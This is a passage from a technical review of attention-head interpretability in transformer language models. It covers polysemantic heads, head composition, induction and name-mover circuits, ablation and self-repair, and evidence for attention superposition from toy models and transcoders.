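The line-width and answer-selection heads each got their name from prompts built around a single task. The name "line-width head" leaves out two behaviours. Prompts about line breaks may contain hardly any split years, so the year-linking behaviour has little chance to appear. The name "answer-selection head" describes one instance of a broader behaviour, attending to relevant content. In a set of multiple-choice questions, the relevant content is always the correct answer, so "attends to the correct answer" and "attends to relevant content" predict the same attention maps, and more questions of this type cannot distinguish them.

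A narrow task can even make a useful head look harmful. Several studies of particular tasks had found heads in GPT-2 small that consistently favoured the wrong answer. *Copy Suppression* examined one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), across the whole training distribution. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's probability. This corrects the model's tendency to copy too readily and makes its probabilities more accurate overall. In tasks where the right answer is a word from the prompt, the same behaviour lowers the right answer's probability.

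Ordinary text also has limitations. A behaviour that is rare in the sample may never appear among the strongest examples, and real sentences vary in many ways at once. Luger and colleagues worked out part of what a fourth head does with place names only after writing their own test sentences.

### What would show that a head has one job

A head has more than one job if it shows two unrelated behaviours that both affect the model's output. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed this for head 10.2 of GPT-2 small. They wrote one set of prompts in which the model had to repeat a digit, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and another in which it had to continue a web address. They ablated each head in layer 10 one at a time, and removing head 10.2 did the most damage on both sets.

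A claim that a head has only one job is much harder to support, since it covers all the text that the model might process. The description of the job has to be precise enough to predict when the head will be active on new text and what it will write. Researchers can then look for activity that the description doesn't predict and for predicted activity that doesn't occur. Kissane and colleagues did this for a single feature, which predicts "board" as the next token by induction. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive. They checked each by hand and found that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because induction pointed more strongly to another token.

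Nobody has described the answer-selection head very well, as Luger and colleagues acknowledge. The description "relevant content" is so loose that a reader could make almost any attended token fit it afterwards. *Copy Suppression* describes head 10.7 better, with an account that explains 76.9% of the head's impact. That supports one main role but leaves nearly a quarter unexplained.

Another way to test whether a head has three jobs is to build three heads that each do one of them, then check whether their combined output matches the original's. Luger and colleagues propose this test for the line-width head but have not run it.

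Heads that share a label can still work differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant, but head 5.1 depends on a longer match than head 5.5. Kissane and colleagues measured how strongly each head attended to the token that induction predicts, using random sequences with repeats of different lengths. Head 5.5 already had an average attention weight of 0.7 when only one preceding token matched, while head 5.1 stayed below 0.3 until at least two tokens matched, then rose above 0.7. The researchers next took real passages with a longer match and replaced one of the matching tokens. The average for head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

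### What the 90% figure counts

The best-known figure for how common polysemantic heads are comes from the same paper by Kissane and colleagues. They estimate in the abstract that "at least 90%" of the heads in GPT-2 small have multiple unrelated roles. One person, Robert Krzyzanowski, inspected all 144 heads to get this figure.

The team first trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the outputs of all 12 heads, placed side by side. Each feature is a list of 12 blocks of 64 numbers, one block per head. To estimate how much of a feature belongs to a head, the team divided the norm of that head's block by the sum of the norms of all 12 blocks. Krzyzanowski then looked at the ten features with the largest share for each head. Judging by these features, the early layers mostly handled single tokens and pairs of tokens, while the middle layers handled more abstract material, such as phrases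 about reasoning and justification. Familiar types such as induction and successor heads turned up again, along with new ones such as a head that copies prepositions.

In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 are 90% of the total. This 90% counts heads whose ten most prominent features did not all seem to one reader to belong together, not heads that experiments have shown to do two jobs, although head 10.2 is a confirmed case. It also doesn't reflect how often a head does each thing, so a head that copies names nearly all the time and does something else once in a thousand tokens counts the same as one that does two things equally often.

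The main text words the claim more carefully than the abstract, using "about 90%" and "at least two different tasks". The estimate could still be too high or too low. Ten features are a small sample, so some of the 14 heads may have other jobs that the sample missed. But Kissane and colleagues say they may also have overlooked heads whose features share a more abstract theme. Such a theme can be easy to miss, as with the answer-selection head, whose features look unrelated until someone compares them through the head's key matrix. Luger and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders tend to split a behaviour such as copying or succession into many features, even when it might be better to treat it as one. The inspection therefore doesn't support a claim as strong as "at least 90%", but it does suggest that heads with a single obvious theme are a minority in this model.

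### Several functions inside a name mover

A head can also have internal parts that serve the same job. GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads, which researchers identified on the recipient's-name task that Venkatesh also used. These heads attend to the recipient's name and copy it. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, took several of them apart with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a QK matrix, and leaving out constant terms, the attention score between positions i and j becomes

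score = (1 / √d_head) Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(x_j · v_k)

x_i and x_j are the residual vectors at the two positions. Each term k has a direction u_k for the attending position, a direction v_k for the attended position, and a strength σ_k. With d_head = 64, a head's score is the sum of 64 such terms.

Ahmad and colleagues gave every piece a dial between 0 and 1, then trained the dials to be as low as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On the name task they could discard about 91% of the pieces in the model, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. In head 9.6, three of the pieces with high settings had recognisable roles:

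| Piece | What it does | Dial setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Gives the first token of the text a score 20 to 25 times larger than later tokens | 0.53 |
| 7th | Separates names and other entities (average +3.5) from actions such as "went" (average −4.4) | 0.64 |
| 28th | Raises the score of names, often more at their first mention | 0.97 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe these as independent computations within one head. This differs from what the line-width head does, because at least the 7th and 28th pieces help with the same job, finding the right name. The pieces are also not fully independent, because the head adds all the terms before a single softmax and so produces only one attention map. Singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's computation divides along them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification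 for assuming that it does.

Their most direct causal evidence comes from OV matrices in a different task, in which the model chooses "he" or "she". They took the directions that seemed to carry gender and replaced the value along each with its average for the opposite gender. This turned 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions into "he". To reverse every prediction, they had to make the directions five times as strong as in the real model. So these directions affect the choice of pronoun, but at normal strength they account for much less of the model's choice of "she" than of "he". For head 9.6, the dial settings come only from sentences about people giving things to each other, so a piece that the method discarded there might still matter on other text.

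## How heads depend on one another

In a model with one attention layer, each head contributes its own term to the logits. With a second layer this changes, because the heads there read residual vectors that already contain what the first layer's heads wrote. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to which of the later head's matrices picks up the earlier head's output:

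- In Q-composition it enters through W_Q and changes the query, so it affects where the later head attends from that position.
- In K-composition it enters through W_K and changes the key, so it affects which other positions attend to that one.
- In V-composition it enters through W_V and changes what the later head moves.

Let e_i be the embedding at position i and h_i the vector that one earlier head added there. Leaving out the scaling, a later head's attention score for positions i and j is

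(e_i + h_i) W_QK (e_j + h_j)ᵀ = e_i W_QK e_jᵀ + h_i W_QK e_jᵀ + e_i W_QK h_jᵀ + h_i W_QK h_jᵀ

A first-layer head has only the term e_i W_QK e_jᵀ, which compares two tokens. The term with h_i but not h_j is Q-composition, the term with h_j but not h_i is K-composition, and the term with both combines the two.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Induction heads depend on K-composition. Suppose the text is "START A B C A" and the model must predict the next token. B is a good guess because it followed A last time. But B's embedding contains no information about the A before it, so the induction head needs that information from an earlier layer.

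1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the identity of that earlier token into directions of its own, so at B it writes "preceded by A".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from those directions. Its query at the last A matches keys that mean "preceded by A".
3. The match is at B, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then raises the logit of the attended token, which is B.

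| Position | Token | What the previous-token head wrote | Match with the query of the last A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | preceded by START | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

Neither attention map explains the prediction by itself. The previous-token head's map has the same diagonal stripe in every text. B's attention to A lets a later position find B here, but the map could also suggest that A helps to predict what comes after B. The induction head's map is more informative because it shows the last A attending to the token that the model then predicts. But it puts little weight on the first A, even though the match would disappear if another token replaced it.

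Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where word statistics are no help, and the heads still found the matches. They also estimated composition by comparing the size of the product of two heads' weight matrices with the sizes of the individual matrices. Their original diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads and almost no other composition, but it later turned out to contain a software error. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head account is a simplification even for a two-layer model without feed-forward layers.

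### Virtual heads

V-composition has a different result. If head 1 moves information and head 2 then moves what head 1 wrote, the joint contribution is

(A₂ A₁) X (W_OV¹ W_OV²)

When a later head moves information that an earlier head wrote, their combined effect has the same form as the output of a single head, with A₂A₁ as its attention map and W_OV¹W_OV² as its OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. If both heads attend one token back, the virtual head attends two tokens back, and neither head's own attention map shows this. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair is a possible virtual head.

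Elhage and colleagues tested whether virtual heads mattered in their two-layer model. They fixed all the attention maps and ran the model repeatedly, substituting head outputs saved from the previous run, which let them cut every path through more than a chosen number of heads. Removing the virtual heads made little difference to the model's error, though they suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models. The result doesn't apply to Q- or K-composition, because the experiment held the attention maps fixed.

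### Name movers and the heads that steer them

Q-composition is central to the first large circuit that researchers traced in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their explanation uses 26 heads of seven kinds. The main chain has three parts:

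- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write that this name is a repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and write a signal that enters the name movers' queries.
- Name movers attend from "to" to "Mary" and copy the name. The signal in their queries steers them away from "John".

The researchers found these links by path patching. They ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, then replaced a head's original output with its output from that sentence, but only along the direct route to a chosen target, such as the name movers' queries. Four heads, called the S-inhibition heads, had a clear effect on the name movers' queries.

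The name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Their attention maps therefore show which name the model copied, but that choice depends in large part on information other heads computed about "John".

### Removing heads one at a time and together

Researchers studied causal dependence before they discovered these circuits. In 2019, two groups removed heads from translation models to see how many the models needed.

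In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one head at a time to zero in an English–French translation model with 16 heads per layer. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads changed the BLEU score significantly when removed, and removing four of those eight improved it. Most layers also worked about as well with only their best head, but reducing the last encoder–decoder attention layer to one head lowered the score by more than 13 BLEU points.

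Fewer heads proved dispensable when Michel and colleagues removed them from the whole model at once. They could prune about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% in a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, before performance fell sharply. Part of the difference comes from the decoder's attention to the encoder, which tolerated pruning worst. But even in the encoder's self-attention, where 88 of 96 heads had seemed dispensable one by one, keeping only a fifth of the heads lowered the BLEU score from 36 to around 30.

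Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned much further. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate, then continued training with a penalty on open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. Heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's object, tended to be pruned last.

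The pruning result from Voita and colleagues is good evidence that an encoder can work with ten heads, but the original encoder may have used more. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the work of the pruned heads, but they kept training the encoder during pruning, so its remaining heads could.

### Self-repair

Heads can also make up for a missing head without further training. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing all three name movers reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads to that lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

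McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw the same thing with whole layers. After they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a training method that encourages backups by switching off random parts of the network.

These early results came from narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct next token's logit, excluding any effect through later components. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the head's output is replaced with its output on unrelated text. Self-repair is the difference between the two, so if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

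Across several model families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in which later components compensate for a head's removal, but the repair was incomplete and irregular. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair happens without backup heads. Suppose a token's logit is 10 and a head in the last layer supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head should lower the logit to 9.5, but it also usually shortens the residual vector, and the final normalisation divides by something proportional to that vector's length. If the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the logit is about 9.7, so it falls by about 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. They trace another part to small sets of feed-forward units that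 normally erase some of a head's output, and erase less when the head is removed.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested whether repair depends on model size, using the name task and six Pythia models. They compared the models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from the heads that retrieve the name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for slightly more than the full loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, the output still fell by about 0.38 logits.

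One reason for self-repair is that copy-suppression heads, such as 10.7 in GPT-2 small, suppress the name less when the retrieving heads write less of it. The answer then regains some of its lead. Before ablation, the copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so they could restore much less of the lead there. If this holds beyond one task with templated sentences, ablation underestimates the importance of heads less in large models than in the small ones where researchers discovered self-repair.

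In the other study, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether "backup" is the right word. They argue that the compensating components oppose the signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on when something breaks. In their view, ablation only removes the signal these components were opposing. An ordinary ablation can't separate the two accounts because it tests a single level of damage.

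They therefore changed the signal in steps. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged pairs of statements, one true and one false. In each model, one or two feed-forward units accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these units from their values on one statement towards their values on the other, and measured how much 81 later directions contributed. If a direction were a backup that switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 directions had a clear slope, and straight lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at intermediate settings fairly well. Of the 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

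Most of this evidence concerns feed-forward units on one task, and according to the paper, another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. In the same paper's test of name-task heads in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. The figures from Gong and colleagues also fit a graded response, since the backup heads already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model and contributed more with each name mover removed. On either account, the contribution of these heads depends on what the name movers write.

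### What a small ablation effect leaves open

If removing a head changes little, the head may be irrelevant, the model may have been using it and other components made up for its loss, or it may be a backup that matters only when another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same zero effect when ablated, by constructing an example. No score based on those measurements can tell the two apart, but once the main component is gone, only removing the backup has an effect.

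The simplest way to separate these cases is to measure the head's direct effect in the intact model and compare it with the change after ablation. If the direct effect is large but the change is small, something compensated for the ablation. This test misses heads that work through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. Path patching is more suitable for those.

Another test is to remove heads together. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing every combination would take too long, so Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of heads already missing, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. On their measure, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is random, the method scored 0.94 for finding the eight known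 backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score dropped to 0.40 when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the high score depended on removing the name movers in particular.

How well this works elsewhere is less certain. The ranking agreed with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

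The most direct test is to freeze the possible backups. The experimenter removes the head under study and holds the others at the outputs they had in the intact model, so they can't respond. Freezing the eight known backups in GPT-2 small cost a further 0.57 logits. Gupta and colleagues did this at three sizes shown here, after removing roughly 0.8 to 0.9 logits of direct contribution:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss when other heads can respond | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and copy-suppression heads frozen |
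|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ordinary ablation would suggest that the removed heads were useless or slightly harmful. With the other heads frozen, the loss is nearly equal to the removed heads' contribution. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the responses of the remaining heads add up to only 0.07 logits, yet freezing the selected backups increased the loss by 0.30, so individual responses can matter even when their total is small. Freezing also has a limitation. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss was about twice the contribution removed, because holding heads at their old values also disturbs whatever comes after them.

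### Signals between heads

Composition and self-repair show that heads are not causally independent. Heads could still be channels in a weaker sense if they affect one another through a few narrow signals that researchers can identify. Researchers could then study the dependence one signal at a time.

The tool for finding such signals is the singular value decomposition of the QK matrix, with its paired directions u_k and v_k, which *Beyond Components* used on the name movers. Writing the residual vector at the attending position as the sum of the outputs o_m of all earlier components, including the embedding, and again leaving out the scaling, gives

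score = Σ_m Σ_k σ_k (o_m · u_k)(x_j · v_k)

Each term in the expansion is the effect of one earlier component writing along one direction. The same expansion works for the attended position. The algebra is exact, but it is only helpful if a few terms account for most of the total.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that attention scores in GPT-2 small often depend on only a few directions on the name task. They split each score into 64 terms, one per direction, and set aside as noise the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less. If the terms were 6, 4, 1, 1 and −2, for example, the last three would cancel, leaving 6 and 4 as the signal. Usually 20 or fewer directions remained, and often only two or three. They could then look for the earlier heads that had written along those directions.

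Neither this approach nor *Beyond Components* explained why a model's features should line up with singular vectors. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) offer a reason in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a small artificial model with 20 known features in 10 dimensions, and taught one head to attend whenever one feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. They also prove that the alignment is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when they don't overlap too much. With 20 pairs of features to detect, the pairs still lined up, because training made the relevant features nearly perpendicular.

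Nobody knows the true features in real models, so the researchers tested whether a few directions dominate each attention score, as the explanation implies. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. The result supports the explanation but doesn't show that any particular singular vector is a feature.

Attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella introduced in 2025, uses the decomposition to identify which signals would have to be missing for a head to stop attending to a given token. Franco, Rohr and colleagues describe an improved version, ACC++, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). The original method chose components and directions separately and used a linear approximation of attention. ACC++ considers every pairing of component and direction, and checks the actual attention weight after the softmax.

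For each head and pair of tokens, the method ranks candidate signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight. It then subtracts them one by one, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. It repeats this for the heads that sent the signals, and for the heads before those, to build a graph for one prompt from a single run of the model. On the name task, the average graph for GPT-2 small has 154 connections instead of the 639 that ACC gave, and for the larger Gemma-2 2B it has 215 instead of 7,086. Most signals use a single direction.

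The graphs also show that one head can do the same job using different signals. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a name mover. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to find the name. When the recipient comes first in the pair, this mark would point to the wrong person, and the head instead receives more general signals about parallel structure. Its attention map looks much the same in both cases, with a high weight on the right name. A multilingual model used many of the same heads for prompts in four languages, but partly different signals.

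These models contain good candidates for separate channels, but the candidates are narrower than heads. Each one connects a component to a later head along a particular direction, and which ones are active depends on the prompt.

It is less clear how much of a model's computation this method covers. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether a second model could use it to tell texts with a strong signal from random ones. This worked for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The method defines a cause by its effect on an attention weight, though removing some of the signals often affected performance on the name task too. The graphs explain where heads attend, so they leave out V-composition. If a signal comes from a feed-forward layer, the trace stops at that layer.

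## Computation spread across several heads

Composition links heads in different layers. Heads in the same layer can also contribute to the same computation, because the layer adds their outputs. If a behaviour exists only in that sum, someone who studies the heads one at a time will miss it.

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads, each of which also takes part in other behaviours. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed it by analogy with feed-forward layers, which can store more features than they have units as long as few features are active at once. The note used the name "attentional features" for relationships between pairs of tokens that correspond to a combination of heads.

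### A pattern that neither head shows

Two heads and three positions are enough for an example. Suppose a token attends to three positions with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) in head 1 and (0, 0.5, 0.5) in head 2. The positions contain amounts s₁, s₂ and s₃ of some feature. Both heads move this feature into the same direction of the residual stream, but head 1's OV circuit multiplies it by +1 and head 2's by −1. Along that direction, the layer adds

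(0.5 s₁ + 0.5 s₂) − (0.5 s₂ + 0.5 s₃) = 0.5 s₁ − 0.5 s₃

The heads' combined output is what a single head would add if its weights could be (0.5, 0, −0.5). The layer compares position 1 with position 3, and position 2 cancels out even though each head gives it half of its attention. No single head could do this, because softmax weights are never negative and an OV circuit treats a feature the same way at every position, so all of a head's contributions from one feature have the same sign.

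The same two heads can combine differently for other features. If both move a second feature with a factor of +1, the combined weights for that feature are (0.5, 1, 0.5). If only head 1 moves a third feature, its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Two heads can therefore produce three or more patterns, but each is a weighted sum of the same two attention maps. They could not reproduce three unrelated patterns exactly.

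### Polysemantic heads without superposition

A polysemantic head has several jobs, whereas in superposition several heads share a job. Either can occur without the other:

| | Each behaviour stays in one head | A behaviour spans several heads |
|---|---|---|
| Each head has one behaviour | Heads are separate channels | Heads duplicate or divide one job |
| Heads have several behaviours | Polysemantic heads without superposition | Attention superposition |

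The lower left cell is possible because a head can use different output directions for different behaviours, as the line-width head may do. A feed-forward unit has only one output direction, so if it has two functions, the model needs other units to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues describe this as superposition by definition.

Polysemantic heads, however common, are therefore weak evidence for superposition. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) count them as evidence in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, citing successor heads that also complete acronyms and copy text. They also cite the 90% figure for GPT-2 small, which they describe as the share of heads that researchers tried and failed to interpret. But that figure was an estimate of how many heads are polysemantic, and a polysemantic head need not share any of its jobs with other heads.

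### What the toy models leave unproved

The hypothesis started with toy models, tiny networks trained on artificial tasks. A single head cannot learn patterns like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" together without errors. Anthropic first trained one-layer models on random tokens in which some patterns of this kind appeared unusually often. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

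Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can handle a large number of these patterns without any error. Applied to the "keep" example, the method works as follows:

- Head A attends from the current token to itself and raises the word that would complete the phrase, so "in" raises "mind" and "at" raises "bay".
- Head B attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the opposite of what head A writes.

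| Text so far | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | "mind" +5 | nothing | "mind" +5 |
| keep … at | "bay" +5 | nothing | "bay" +5 |
| … in, without "keep" | "mind" +5 | "mind" −5 | 0 |

Together the heads carry out one conditional rule, so they are not storing more behaviours than they have room for. Trained models don't separate the two roles this neatly; they divide the patterns between the heads. Still, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description. The computation had looked like superposition partly because nobody had understood the algorithm.

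A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), assumes that the separate behaviours exist. It starts with five "true" behaviours, each with its own random attention map A_i and OV matrix W_i, and asks a model with two heads to reproduce their combined output. The model receives the five maps ready-made. All it learns is a table of mixing factors with two rows and five columns, which it uses both to blend the five maps into two and to blend the five OV matrices into two. If m_i is the column of factors for behaviour i, the two heads together produce

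Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) A_i X W_j

before a final step that sets negative values to zero. The terms with i = j are the five behaviours. The terms with i ≠ j are interference, in which the model attends where one behaviour should attend but moves what another should move. Interference would vanish if all five columns were perpendicular, but each column has only two entries, and a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions.

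After training, the five columns had a geometric arrangement much like that of features in toy models of feed-forward layers. Superposition appeared when the OV matrices were mostly zeros and tended to disappear otherwise. The formula suggests this is because a matrix of mostly zeros moves little information and so causes little interference.

The toy model shows that superposition can be a good solution when a model has more behaviours than heads and those behaviours rarely collide, but not that real heads can reach that solution. A real head has to compute its attention map from queries and keys through a softmax, while the toy model could blend finished maps in any proportions, including negative ones. The five behaviours were also given in advance, so the toy model can't show whether real layers contain such behaviours.

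In another toy model, called "OV-coherent", heads work together for a different reason. The input is a series of numbers that ends in 0 and contains exactly two numbers between 1 and 4. Each pair has its own correct output, so the attending token is always the same but the output depends on two other positions. Two heads solve this perfectly by ranking the numbers in different orders. One attends to the first number present in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other uses the order 1, 4, 3, 2.

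Suppose the text contains a 3 and a 4. The head that prefers 2 attends to the 3, which means there is no 2, so it can raise the outputs for 3-1, 3-3 and 3-4 but not 3-2. The other head attends to the 4, which means there is no 1, so it raises 4-2, 4-3 and 4-4. The pair of 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise. Each head's output therefore depends on tokens it does not attend to, and neither head identifies the answer alone. But a single head can also solve this task if its d_head is at least 4, so the task itself does not require splitting the computation across heads.

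### Heads tuned to one another

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of sharing in a small model whose behaviours the researchers had not designed. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to name handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters, then a third to label. The data had 12,800 kinds of character, but each layer had only eight heads, with d_head = 8.

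By the end of training, the second-layer heads attended from the third character to its usual label, if the prompt contained it, and copied that label to the output. Averaged over many prompts, all eight heads looked alike, and their attention weight on the right label levelled off at around 0.8 instead of 1. On individual prompts, though, their attention could differ a great deal.

To find out whether 0.8 was a flaw, the researchers sharpened one head's attention by lowering the temperature of its softmax, which increases the differences between scores. The sharper head did better when the other second-layer heads were switched off, but sharpening one head often made the whole model worse when all eight were running. How sharp a head should be therefore depends on the other heads, and a researcher who tested one head alone would wrongly conclude that training had left it too imprecise.

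Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads store thousands of character–label pairs in superposition, but call this somewhat speculative. A simpler possibility is that each head makes errors on different characters, which the other heads normally correct. Sharpening one head would also strengthen its errors, and the others could no longer outweigh them. That would explain the result without any label being stored in a pattern across heads.

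### Features that may use several heads

The first large comparison in a language model came from Anthropic in 2025. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, used a new kind of transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to imitate part of a model using many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Their multi-token transcoder imitates an attention layer in three steps:

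1. An encoder reads the residual vector at each position and computes how active each feature is there.
2. Each feature moves between positions using its own blend of the original heads' attention maps. The blend can include negative amounts.
3. A decoder adds each feature's direction to the output at the positions where it arrives.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, and ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

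Some of the features, like the subtraction example, have a positive weight on the current token and a negative weight on the one before, a combination that no softmax could produce. These features were common, but the researchers don't know what they are for. One suggestion is that they detect changes from one token to the next, as an edge detector does in an image.

The comparison inherently favors spreading, because a feature that can use any blend of heads can also use just one. The unrestricted transcoder should therefore never do worse than the single-head version if training goes well, so only the size of the gap is informative. A gap of two to four times is large, but it could arise if several heads did the same job with slightly different maps. The single-head version would then need a separate feature for each of those heads, even if each head made sense by itself.

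Jermyn and colleagues also looked for representations shared between layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach comparable error. They consider this significant evidence for sharing across layers. However, the residual stream carries much of the same information through both layers, so the value vectors of heads that work separately could still share many features.

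### Thousands of narrow heads

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, a method from He and colleagues, replaces the attention layer more completely. It uses thousands of artificial heads, or attention units, that together learn to predict the original layer's output. Each unit reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back to it, and only the most active units contribute at each position.

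| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

The units learn new attention maps instead of blending the original ones, and groups of 64 or 128 units share a map to save parameters. Many units are narrower versions of known heads. For example, some do induction only for surnames or for a single word. In automated tests of how well a human-readable description fits each unit, the units scored about as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

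About 25% of the units were spread over several of the original heads. In Pythia-160M, a unit that does induction for the word "you" was split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads themselves, so they may be doing the same job rather than producing a behaviour that exists only in their sum. The other 75% or so of the units were not spread over several heads, which suggests that a single head is often still a reasonable place to look for a narrow behaviour.

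The percentage is the share of units, rather than whole behaviours, that are spread across heads. Like sparse autoencoders, the method splits broad behaviours such as copying into many units. If two induction heads share their work, each word-specific piece of that work could count as another unit spread across heads. A different unit size could therefore give a different percentage for the same model.

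Several units can also share a computation. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Each unit is easy to describe, but identifying the number takes all three, because only 36 fits them all.

### One query–key pair in most of a layer's heads

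Transcoders and Low-Rank Sparse Attention both train a substitute for the layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, instead splits each of the model's own weight matrices into a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A second network learns to estimate which pieces the model needs at each position. Training favours decompositions that need few pieces at a time. It also penalises any change in the model's output when various combinations of unneeded pieces are removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

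The target was a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads. Its query matrices for all six heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a piece can extend across heads. The same is true of the keys. Leaving out the usual scaling, query piece c and key piece c′ add the following amount to head h's attention score for positions i and j:

(x_i · v_c) × (u_c^h · R u_c′^h) × (x_j · v_c′)

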